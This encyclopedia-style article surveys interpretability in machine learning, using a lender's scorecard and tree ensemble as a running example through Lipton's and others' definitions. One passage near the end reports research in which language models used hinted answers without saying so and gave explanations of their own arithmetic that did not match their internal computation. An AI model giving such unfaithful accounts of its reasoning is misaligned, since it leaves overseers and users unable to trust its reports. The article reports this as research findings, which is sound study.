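# Interpretability in Machine Learning: Concepts, Surveys of Methods, and Regulated Uses

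## Predictive models, black boxes and the demand for explanations

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand a predictive model or its outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces research on it back to at least the early 1990s. This research grew quickly in the 2010s, when banks, hospitals and courts were adopting models that nobody could follow from input to output. The people who ask for interpretability do not all want the same thing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) reviews the technical literature and finds that few authors define the term precisely, though many call their own models interpretable.

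### Learning from past borrowers

Most of these models are produced by supervised learning. A learning algorithm takes a large collection of past cases, each with inputs and a known outcome, and produces a function that predicts the outcome of a new case from its inputs. For example, a lender may want to know which applicants will default, or fail to repay. The inputs might be the age of the applicant's oldest account, the number of late payments and the share of available credit already in use. The outcome is whether the borrower defaulted. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe a learner that receives n records, each a list of m features with its label, and returns a predictor b. For a new applicant with features x, the prediction is ŷ = b(x).

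The training records are a poor test of b, because a flexible enough function can reproduce them exactly, including their random quirks, and still predict badly for new borrowers. So the lender keeps some past borrowers out of the training data and compares b(x) with what those borrowers did. Even on this held-out data, the share of correct predictions can mislead. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a function that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95% of the time but useless, because it identifies none of the defaulters. Credit modellers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

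Building a predictive model takes a good deal of human judgement before any fitting starts. Federal Reserve staff built a credit-scoring model for the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), using the credit records of about 300,000 people as they stood in June 2003 and again 18 months later. "Bad" meant that at least one of a person's accounts had gone 90 days overdue or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession, a write-off or collection. "Good" meant no trouble beyond, at most, one account up to 30 days late. Staff excluded people who fell in between and people whose records were too thin to score, which left 200,437. Such a model predicts trouble by that definition, among people who already have a credit history.

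The output is an estimate. The lender turns it into a decision by applying a cut-off, for example by refusing anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 20%.

### A scorecard and a thousand trees

The simplest choice for b is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A points scorecard is a linear model with few inputs and whole-number weights, so a person can calculate the score by hand.

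Its inputs are usually yes-or-no facts that somebody has to choose. The Federal Reserve staff started with 312 measures of a person's credit history and used a mechanical procedure to divide each one into ranges. For the age of the oldest account, the procedure tried every possible cut-off and kept the one that best separated good payers from bad. It then tried to split the resulting ranges again, stopping when no further split made a statistically significant difference. It also rejected any split that would have made risk rise and then fall as the account got older. The finished model used 19 of the measures, according to the Federal Reserve.

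An invented card for the lender, on which more points mean more risk, might look like this:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| An account 90 days or more overdue in the past two years | 2 |
| Oldest account under three years old | 1 |
| More than half of available credit in use | 1 |
| Three or more applications for credit in the past six months | 1 |
| Oldest account eight years old or more | −1 |

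A standard formula turns the total s into a probability of default: p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s)). The 3 sets the general level of risk, so 3 points on this card means a risk of 50%. An applicant whose oldest account is two years old and who is using 60% of her available credit gets 2 points, an estimated risk of 27%, and the lender turns her down. The card shows both the reasons and a remedy. If she pays her balances down to below half of her limits, she loses a point, her estimated risk falls to 12%, and she gets the loan.

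Real cards can be just as short. Rudin prints a five-line card that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds points for prior arrests and for being under 25 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and converts totals from −1 to 4 into risks from 11.9% to 95.3%. An optimisation algorithm chose the lines and the points. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, trains its models by logistic regression, which fits a linear model and passes its total through a formula like the one above. Lipton notes that the company's technical report gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

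A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests. Each test compares one input with a threshold (is the oldest account under three years old?), and the answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule, and a tree with a dozen leaves is about as easy to read as the scorecard. A tree ensemble combines many trees. Random forests grow them independently on random samples of the data and average their predictions. Boosting grows them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier trees are summed.

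Suppose the lender boosts a thousand trees, each five tests deep. The estimate for an applicant is again a sum put through a formula, F = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₁₀₀₀(x) and then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)), so the last step is the same as the scorecard's. But each tree has up to 31 tests and 32 leaves, so the ensemble has up to 31,000 thresholds and 32,000 leaf values, and one applicant's estimate takes up to 5,000 comparisons. A person could do all the arithmetic by hand and still not understand the estimate. A late payment no longer changes the sum by a fixed amount, because its effect depends on the other inputs tested in the same trees.

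Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, studied a machine-learning model of mortgage default using only its inputs and outputs. They found familiar drivers overall, such as the current interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. But the explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, which could not happen with a plain scorecard.

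Neural networks differ even more from a scorecard. A network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions or far more. Networks dominate work on images and text, where the raw inputs are pixels or words. For a table of credit records, boosted trees are the more common alternative to the scorecard.

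Lenders are drawn to the rival model because they expect better predictions. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* gives the same reason for the spread of machine learning in finance. Melsom, de Lange and colleagues (2022) found that LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, may beat logistic regression at credit scoring in both predictive performance and explainability. Calling a model with 31,000 thresholds more explainable makes sense if explanations added afterwards count, and whether they should is one of the main disagreements in the field.

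### Complexity and secrecy

When people speak of a black box, they usually mean a model like an ensemble of a thousand decision trees. Guidotti and colleagues use the term for a predictor whose reasoning people cannot understand and whose output does not show the reasons behind it. Rudin also includes proprietary models, so a black box may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, proprietary, or both.

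Complexity and secrecy call for different remedies. If the lender published its thousand trees in full, an analyst could see which variables they use, run the model on any imaginary applicant and study it piece by piece, but still could not grasp the model as a whole. If the lender instead kept the five-line card secret, applicants would understand its decisions no better, but publishing one page would fix that. Rudin believes that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used for bail and parole decisions in the United States, is a case of secrecy without much complexity. She also points out that wanting to keep a formula secret gives a company that sells predictions a reason to keep it complicated, because outsiders can reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs.

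Credit scoring has both open and closed models. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, supplied the Federal Reserve with scores from its proprietary TransRisk model. Federal Reserve staff built their own model entirely from stated rules to make the process as transparent as possible, whereas commercial developers often add their own judgement.

Beyond profit, lenders can defend secrecy on the ground that applicants may game a formula they can read. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. On the invented card, someone who owes $6,000 against a limit of $10,000 would shed a point by getting the limit raised to $12,500, with no change in her ability to repay. This defence is limited, though, because FICO and Experian, another credit-reporting company, acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings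 and suggest guides to improving them.

### Who asks, and for what

The applicant and the lender already want different things from an explanation, and they are not the only parties. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that the useful question about a system is to whom it is interpretable, and they work through a loan application among other cases. Adapted to the present lender, with auditors and regulators listed separately, the parties look like this:

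| Party | At the lender | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The data scientists who build and maintain the model | Where does it go wrong, and does it do well for reasons that will last? |
| Decision-maker | The loan officer, or the senior staff who set lending rules | Should I rely on this estimate in this case? |
| Person affected | The applicant | Why was I refused, and what can I change or contest? |
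| Auditor | An internal or outside examiner | Does the model work as documented, and does it treat groups fairly? |
| Regulator | A financial supervisor | Does the lender comply with the law, and can it show that it does? |

A model can score well on held-out data without having learned what its developer intended. Lipton gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may label every orange object a basketball and still do very well on held-out pictures from the same collection.

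The questions also differ in scope. Developers and auditors mostly need a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, while loan officers and applicants need a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches explanation methods to parties on this basis. A sentence such as "you are using more than half of your available credit" may be all the applicant wants, but even a thousand such sentences would be of very little use to an auditor who suspects that the model disadvantages some group. The table does not include every party. Tomsett and colleagues add the past borrowers whose records went into the training data, who may want to know what the lender is doing with those records.

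Regulators and auditors may require rigorous, formal documentation, which can conflict with end-users' desire for simplicity and developers' desire for efficiency, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). In consumer credit, and in automated decisions in Europe more generally, some of the applicant's questions have legal backing that the developer's do not.

### Interpretability and explainability

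Dhar and colleagues report that writers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Usage also differs by community. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), theorists tend to prefer "interpretability", developers use both words, and people concerned with ethics and policy add "intelligibility" and "legibility".

Writers who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in incompatible ways. Rudin calls a model interpretable when its form is constrained so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know of the subject. She uses "explaining" to mean building a second model to imitate a black box, which she regards as a poor substitute for an interpretable model. Tomsett and colleagues define explainability as a system's capacity to clarify its outputs, and interpretability as the understanding a particular person gains from that clarification.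 The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) argued from experimental psychology that the two are distinct requirements. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) ties explainability to how a system reached a decision and interpretability to why, including what the output means to its user.

The lender could keep its thousand trees and send each refused applicant a short explanation, generated afterwards, of why her estimate was high. The model would remain just as uninterpretable by Rudin's standard, but NIST treats describing why a system made a particular prediction as a way to address risks to interpretability. If a procurement contract asked only for "an interpretable model", the lender and its supplier could disagree about whether this one qualifies.

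Below, *interpretability* means a person's ability to understand a model or its outputs, unless a narrower sense is attributed to a particular author. A *black box* is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or is kept secret. A *transparent model* is one that people can understand from its own structure, like the five-line card. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model or a prediction produced after training, and it need not describe how the model computes.

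Defining the terms does not settle whether a given explanation is good, and several kinds of evidence bear on that question. Conceptual analysis can show that two people who both demand interpretability want different things. Literature surveys catalogue existing methods but do not show that they work. Benchmark comparisons run different types of model on the same data, so a lender can learn how much accuracy, if any, it loses by using a scorecard. Proofs and computer tests can show that an explanation misdescribes the model. Experiments with people are needed to test whether loan officers make better decisions when given an explanation. Statutes and what supervisors accept in practice determine what the lender must be able to tell a rejected applicant, regardless of the experimental results.

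## What Lipton's "Mythos of Model Interpretability" argues

In April 2015 Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student at the University of California, San Diego, published a blog post called *The Myth of Model Interpretability* on KDnuggets, a data-science site. He challenged the common belief that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He pointed out that linear models in genomics can have a million inputs, and that if each contributes a little evidence, naming the few largest weights describes hardly any of it. He ended by asking anyone who demands interpretability why they want it, which notion of it they mean, what techniques might provide it, and what they would give up to get it.

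Lipton turned the post into a paper for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning and kept revising it. The workshop version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* listed four objectives that lead people to ask for interpretability. In a 2017 revision, Lipton added a fifth, fairness, and complained that published work hardly addressed contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision. *ACM Queue* published a journal version in May–June 2018, followed by *Communications of the ACM* in October. By then Lipton had also objected that nobody had worked out what would make an explanation correct.

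### The diagnosis

The usual scores for a supervised model, such as accuracy and AUC, need only its predictions and the true outcomes. Lipton infers that people who have those scores and still ask for an interpretation must want something the scores leave out. Usually they cannot write it as a formula. If they could, developers would add it to the training objective, and nobody would need to look inside the model. A hiring algorithm, for example, should balance productivity, ethics and legality, but it is hard to see how a function could measure ethics.

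Lipton argues that people use "interpretability" to stand in for goals they have not managed to state, and that they apply the word to different things because their goals differ. He writes that either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has bothered to write down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about it have a "quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he concluded the latter. The article cites 30 works without explaining how he chose them. These are enough to show that authors use the word in conflicting ways, but not how common each usage is.

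### Five objectives

Many authors want interpretability so that they can trust a model, and Lipton notes that "trust" could mean several things. It could mean confidence that the model predicts well, in which case a test on held-out data is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It could mean feeling at ease with the model, which can come from understanding it even when that understanding has no practical benefit. Or it could mean confidence that the model serves its real aim. For example, a model that forecasts crime to help police chiefs allocate officers might be accurate and still reproduce racial bias in the records, or keep sending officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed.

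Trust can also mean being comfortable giving a model control, and then it matters which cases the model gets right. Suppose the lender's loan officers judge 90 of 100 applicants correctly, and so do two models, A and B. Model A errs on the same ten applicants as the officers, so the lender could replace the officers with it without losing accuracy. Model B errs on ten applicants whom the officers judge correctly, so the lender should keep somebody checking it. The lender could discover this difference by comparing each model's errors with the officers', without knowing how either model works. Lipton suggests that richer performance measures could meet some of the demand for interpretability.

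No score computed from predictions and outcomes can establish causality. A supervised learner minimises prediction error, and correlation is enough for that. Researchers still hope to learn about the world from fitted models, as when a regression links smoking with lung cancer, although some unobserved factor could always be responsible for both. Lipton claims only that interpretation may suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. His blog post illustrates this limit with a model of diabetes, which one would expect to give sugar intake a positive weight. If its developers add blood glucose, a much better predictor, training shifts weight to glucose, and an input like sugar intake may even end up with a negative weight. The model then predicts better, but its weights are a worse guide to what a patient should change.

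Lipton uses "transferability" to mean that a model should keep working when circumstances change. Developers usually split their data at random into training and test cases, so the test score only measures how well the model does on the population it was trained on. Using a model can itself change the circumstances. One pneumonia model rated asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so relying on its ratings could reduce the treatment that had lowered their risk. People can also change the inputs on purpose. Researchers have made image classifiers fail by altering pictures too slightly for a person to notice, although the same classifiers did well on ordinary held-out pictures.

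His other example of deliberate manipulation is a borrower who raises her credit score by asking for higher credit limits. In the 2017 revision, Lipton wrote that such tactics leave the borrower's ability to repay fundamentally unchanged. In both 2018 printings, they "may fundamentally change" that ability. This looks like an editing slip, because if a tactic made borrowers better able to repay, a higher score would be correct and the example would no longer show manipulation.

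Informativeness matters when a person makes the decision and the model only supplies evidence. A doctor who gets a probability of cancer might do better if also shown a few similar past cases, but accuracy measures only the quality of the predictions. Sometimes researchers build a predictive model mainly to explore the structure of their data.

The last goal Lipton discusses is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts already use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and Lipton observes that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. Both metrics are calculated across everyone, so a model can rank people well overall while overstating the risk of one group. The reasons for a decision also matter. The legality of a hiring decision can depend on whether race played a part in it, and a loan applicant can contest a refusal if she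 learns that it rested on a false premise. Lipton reports that people who demand fairness often end up demanding interpretable models, but he does not argue that such models are fairer. A points-based scorecard that anyone can read may still treat a group badly.

### What it takes for a model to be transparent

Lipton sorts the proposed ways to make models interpretable into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the algorithm that trained it.

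A whole model is *simulatable* if a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton also describes this as contemplating the entire model at once, which is a slightly different requirement. A balanced decision tree of depth 10 has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests, but each prediction uses only 10 of the tests. If the tree were used for loan applications, a loan officer could trace one refusal in a minute or two but could never keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work per prediction. In a linear model, the work per prediction grows with the size of the model because every prediction uses every weight.

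What counts as a reasonable time is a matter of judgement. The workshop paper suggested that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters, but that few would expect anyone to contemplate a thousand at once. The journal version omits these figures. In both versions, no family of models is automatically transparent: a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Being able to do the calculations may not be enough either, as with the lender's thousand trees.

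A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A test in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might express how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, even if the inputs are few. Lipton also warns against accepting the weights uncritically. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include factors such as old age.

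An invented population of 2,000 people shows how this happens. Half are vaccinated. Old people are more likely to get the vaccine, so they make up 80% of the vaccinated and only 20% of the unvaccinated.

| | Caught flu, vaccinated | Caught flu, unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 64 of 800 (8%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Young | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |

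Vaccinated people catch flu less often in both age groups but more often overall, because most of them are old and old people are more prone to flu. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of +2.6 percentage points. Adding age as an input changes the weight on vaccination to −2.5 points, midway between the 4-point difference among the old and the 1-point difference among the young. Both weights are calculated correctly, but the positive one compares all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, while the negative one compares people of the same age. An analyst who saw only the first model might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

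Generalized additive models, which add up one separately plotted curve per input, have a related weakness. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several kinds of nonidentifiability, meaning that the data do not determine a single set of curves, and argue for restraint in calling these models interpretable.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear regression, the error plotted against the weights forms a bowl, and mathematicians can prove that training will reach its single lowest point, even on data that nobody has seen yet. (The proof requires inputs that vary separately. If all the vaccinated people were old and all the unvaccinated young, countless pairs of weights would fit equally well.) This guarantee is useful to a lender whose system retrains itself every month. Nobody can give one in advance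 for a deep neural network, and Lipton says researchers do not understand why the training methods for these networks work well. The guarantee does not help a refused applicant, though, and Lipton's blog post had already conceded that people outside machine learning rarely mean algorithmic transparency when they ask for interpretability.

### Explanations after the fact

People have none of these kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through the workings of a loan officer's brain, yet applicants accept her spoken reasons, which may come from a different process than the decision did. Lipton concludes that if humans are interpretable at all, they are interpretable only in the post hoc sense. Some critics have argued that since we trust people whose decisions are opaque, we should not ask more of machines. In a short follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) replies that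 hardly anyone follows this reasoning in practice, because the same critics still ask other people to explain themselves. He adds that people, unlike linear models, can draw on a rich knowledge of how the world works when they give reasons.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes four forms of post hoc explanation, one of which is text. In a system by Krening and colleagues, one model learns to choose actions in a game and another learns to explain the strategy in words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its sentences will resemble what a person would say, whether or not they describe how the first model chose its actions. McAuley and Leskovec linked a model of product ratings to a model of the topics in product reviews and explained a recommendation by listing the top words of the matching topics.

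Visualization is another form. A program called t-SNE plots a network's internal representations in two dimensions, so that similar items are likely to appear close together. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images step by step to activate chosen units in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over the images, probably because the training set contained so many animals. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a picture with high fidelity from its representation deep inside a network, which indicates how much information about the picture remains at that depth.

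Local explanations include saliency maps, which highlight the pixels whose change would most affect the output, and Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case. Lipton warns that moving one pixel can produce a very different saliency map. LIME's explanation may depend strongly on how the analyst divides the picture into patches, and he asks who can say which settings are correct.

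Explanation by example means showing the past cases that the model treats as most similar to the new one. Developers find these cases by comparing the model's internal representations instead of the raw inputs. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment.

This leaves open how to tell a correct explanation from an appealing one. Lipton writes that the literature on text explanations "has dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanation they prefer. He makes the same complaint about visualization and, in his question about settings, about local explanations. He does not extend it to explanation by example, but it applies there too, because different layers of the network may pick out different neighbours.

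Researchers have since proposed at least a minimum standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the usual analysis of the time, they found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The equivalent test for AI is to run an explanation method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. One demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews and an untrained copy of BERT, a language model. A simple classifier could still use the network's internal activity to predict, with some success, whether a review was positive.

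If a method finds as much in a random network as in a trained one, it has explained nothing about the training. Passing this test is less conclusive than failing it, and the paper calls the test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. The field has not agreed on a stronger test, and a February 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, finds no consensus on how to measure the quality of an interpretation.

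### Testing the conclusions

Lipton's best-known conclusion is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. His three notions of transparency sort some typical cases like this:

| Model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 plain inputs | Yes | Yes, but weights depend on the other inputs | Yes |
| Linear, a million plain inputs | No | Yes, with the same caveat | Yes, with enough data |
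| Linear, 20 heavily engineered inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deep network, raw inputs | No | Inputs only | No |

If a linear model and a deep network use the same inputs, the linear model is at least as transparent by every criterion. Lipton's case depends on comparing models that perform about equally well. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, while a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made inputs to perform as well. He cites his own work on hospital records, in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with inputs whose meaning was no longer clear.

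He describes this as a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability, which overstates how decomposable the network is. By his definition, a decomposable model has intuitive inputs, parameters and calculations, and only the inputs of a deep network are intuitive. Lipton also says deep networks have a clear advantage for some kinds of post hoc explanation, because people can visualize or verbalize their rich internal representations. That advantage is hard to value as long as nobody can tell which explanations are correct. His point that linear models are not always interpretable is still useful, and it means a buyer has to check how many inputs a model has and what they mean.

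Lipton also concludes that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say which definition they mean. This takes little effort and would settle disputes like the one between the lender and its supplier over a contract for "an interpretable model". The contract could require, for instance, that a loan officer be able to recompute any score by hand within five minutes. Developers can show directly that a model is transparent, he writes, but for a post hoc explanation they should fix an objective and produce evidence that the explanation achieves it.

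Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, build on Lipton's critique but reject that asymmetry. They compare interpretability methods to an X-ray, which is good for finding fractures but does not make a doctor "understand" the patient's health. They consider "debugging the model" too broad a purpose to test, unlike detecting whether an image model recognises tennis rackets by the players holding them. They would require the same evidence for explanations from transparent models and from methods applied afterwards. That seems right, because a scorecard that an officer can recompute may still not help her notice a bad decision. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and questions whether there is an important black box problem, given how imprecise the word "interpretability" is.

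Lipton also argues that transparency can conflict with the larger aims of artificial intelligence. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match or surpass people at a complex task. Building a transparent model to win doctors' trust might lead to worse care if a black box would have caught more disease. He warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's prejudice against new methods. These concerns apply only if the transparent model predicts worse, which can only be determined by comparing models on the particular data. In the follow-up essay, he adds that few researchers had asked doctors exactly what they would refuse to accept.

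Lipton's warning that post hoc explanations can mislead has held up best. Developers who tune explanations until users like them may, intentionally or not, end up with explanations that are plausible but false. As a human precedent, he cites admissions officers who attributed decisions to qualities like leadership when the real reason was race or gender.

Language models now provide a direct test, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Models usually gave the suggested answer and justified it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined something like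 a lookup table with a calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. The review classed 21.7% of 1,000 papers on written-out reasoning from 2024 and 2025 as resting a central claim on the text being a true account of the computation. Lipton could show by argument that an explanation might mislead, but finding out how often this happens took experiments.

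### What has dated

Lipton limited the article to supervised learning, citing its dominance in practical use. That scope still fits credit scoring, but it fits language models less well, since developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. Lipton expected reinforcement learning to meet some of the objectives, because such a system can learn the effects of its actions. He doubted that it would help with fairness, because somebody still has to define the reward.

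Lipton's division between transparency and post hoc explanation has also become harder to apply. He imagined one model making the prediction and a separate one explaining it, but a language model does both. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside a network, which Lipton would have classed as transparency, but they do so after training and on models that are far from simulatable. Barez and colleagues therefore use a looser form of his decomposability, in which an explanation has to cover only the parts of the computation that matter causally.

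The journal text also states that today's predictive models "are not capable of reasoning at all". That is still true of the lender's scorecard and its thousand trees, but no longer of AI in general. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that every step is valid. There was no human-readable version. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the hypothesis but do not explain the proof.

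## Other accounts of what interpretability is

Lipton asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they mean. Other researchers have proposed their own definitions, some based on what a person can do with a model and some on the model's form. The choice of definition matters to the lender, which can either use the five-line scorecard or keep its thousand trees and send each refused applicant a short note about why her estimated risk was high. The scorecard is interpretable under all the definitions below, but they differ on whether the trees and the note are.

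### Understandable to a person

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition covers both post hoc explanations and transparent models, and leaves what counts as understandable to be determined by experiment. They complain that researchers relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", for example by declaring rule lists interpretable and then looking for the most accurate one.

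They do not think every system needs to be interpretable. A machine that sorts mail by postal code does not need to be, either because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. The need comes from what they call incompleteness, which means that people cannot write down everything they want from a system and so cannot train it or test it for all of that. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. The lender's estimate of 27% is uncertain in the same way, and the lender can use data on past borrowers to measure how far off such estimates tend to be. Fairness is harder, because the lender may protect the groups it thought of and miss a bias it never considered. An explanation can make such a bias visible.

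Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation, which would look like this at the lender:

| Level | Who takes part | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Do loan officers catch more bad decisions when they see the note? |
| Human-grounded | Anyone, doing a simplified task | Can people who read the note predict what the model will do? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | How many lines does the card have? |

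They suggest two simplified tasks that suit the lender. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would change it to a desired one. Anyone who can add up points can do both tasks with the card. A note that reads "you are using more than half of your available credit" helps less, because the applicant can guess that she should use less credit but not whether 45% would be low enough.

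Counting lines is the easiest test to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but they also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. But they suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they already know to a smaller, more opaque one.

### What people want to know when they ask why

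Miller (2017) thought AI researchers were judging explanations by their own intuitions, so for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* he surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He adopted Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining the decision is one way to provide that understanding, and making decisions that are easier to understand is another.

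His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People rarely want to know simply why something happened. They want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil, and they often leave the foil unspoken. Take the applicant whose oldest account is two years old and who uses 60% of her available credit. She scores 2 points on the card and the lender refuses her. She might have any of these foils in mind:

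| Her question | Answer from the card |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | You have a new account and high credit use, and either one alone would have been acceptable. |
| Why me and not my neighbour, who also uses 60% of his credit? | His oldest account is ten years old. |
| Why now, when you approved me last year? | You were using 40% of your credit then. |

All three answers are true, but the neighbour's account history does not help someone who wants to know what has changed since last year. Miller also found that people expect one or two causes, selected from a much longer list, and that they give explanations as part of a conversation and fit them to what the listener already believes. Statistics alone tend to disappoint people, since an applicant who is told that "27% of people with your score default" is left wondering why those people default.

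On this account, neither printing the whole card nor tracing all 5,000 comparisons the trees make would be enough to count as an explanation. A note could be a good explanation if it addresses the right foil. But Miller's criteria concern both what people find satisfying and what is true, and these can differ. He observes that someone who explains a decision to win trust may do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation. A lender that wants fewer complaints also has an incentive to choose the more convincing explanation.

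Others dispute parts of this account. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that not all explanations are contrastive, and that some contrasts are between models or datasets. For instance, the lender's developers may want to know why refusals rose after they retrained the model. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, object that Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same. They would define interpretability separately, as the ability to provide an interpretation.

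### Interpretability in the form of the model

Rudin looks for interpretability in constraints on the model, and she thinks the right constraints depend on the subject. For tables of meaningful facts, she often favours sparsity, meaning few terms, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Her training objective for a rule list or tree f makes the cost of complexity explicit:

minimise (share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

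With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Lipton thought people asked for interpretability because they could not write down what they wanted. Rudin writes down some of it by penalizing the number of rules, although size is still a proxy that somebody has to validate.

Sparsity makes no sense for the pixels of a photograph, so she constrains image models differently. She and her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, so showing them to a user is not a post hoc explanation.

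A constraint can also come from knowledge of the subject. The Federal Reserve staff imposed one when they rejected any split that made risk rise and then fall as an account aged. The lender could likewise constrain its thousand trees so that an extra late payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk. Rudin describes a spectrum from such lightly constrained models to fully transparent ones, in which people understand how all the variables work together. The constrained trees would be slightly interpretable by her definition, and the card far more so.

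Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what people actually grasp when they understand a simple model. He considers only the function that the trained model computes, and leaves aside whether it is true to the world. He finds that the answer differs between model families:

| Model | Formula | How people grasp it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | f = β + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | Each input has the same effect everywhere, so its effect on one case reveals its effect on all. |
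| Decision tree | f = cᵢ for every x in region Rᵢ | The tree divides all cases into regions. One region reveals nothing about the next, so people start from the whole tree. |
| Additive | f = α + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) | The formula shows that inputs do not interact, so people can study a separate plot of each curve. |

The lender's card fits two of these descriptions. It is linear in its yes-or-no facts and additive in the age of the oldest account, where the curve steps down from 1 point to 0 at three years and to −1 at eight. Its effects are even only when measured in points, since losing one point lowers an applicant's risk from 27% to 12%, while losing another lowers it only to 5%.

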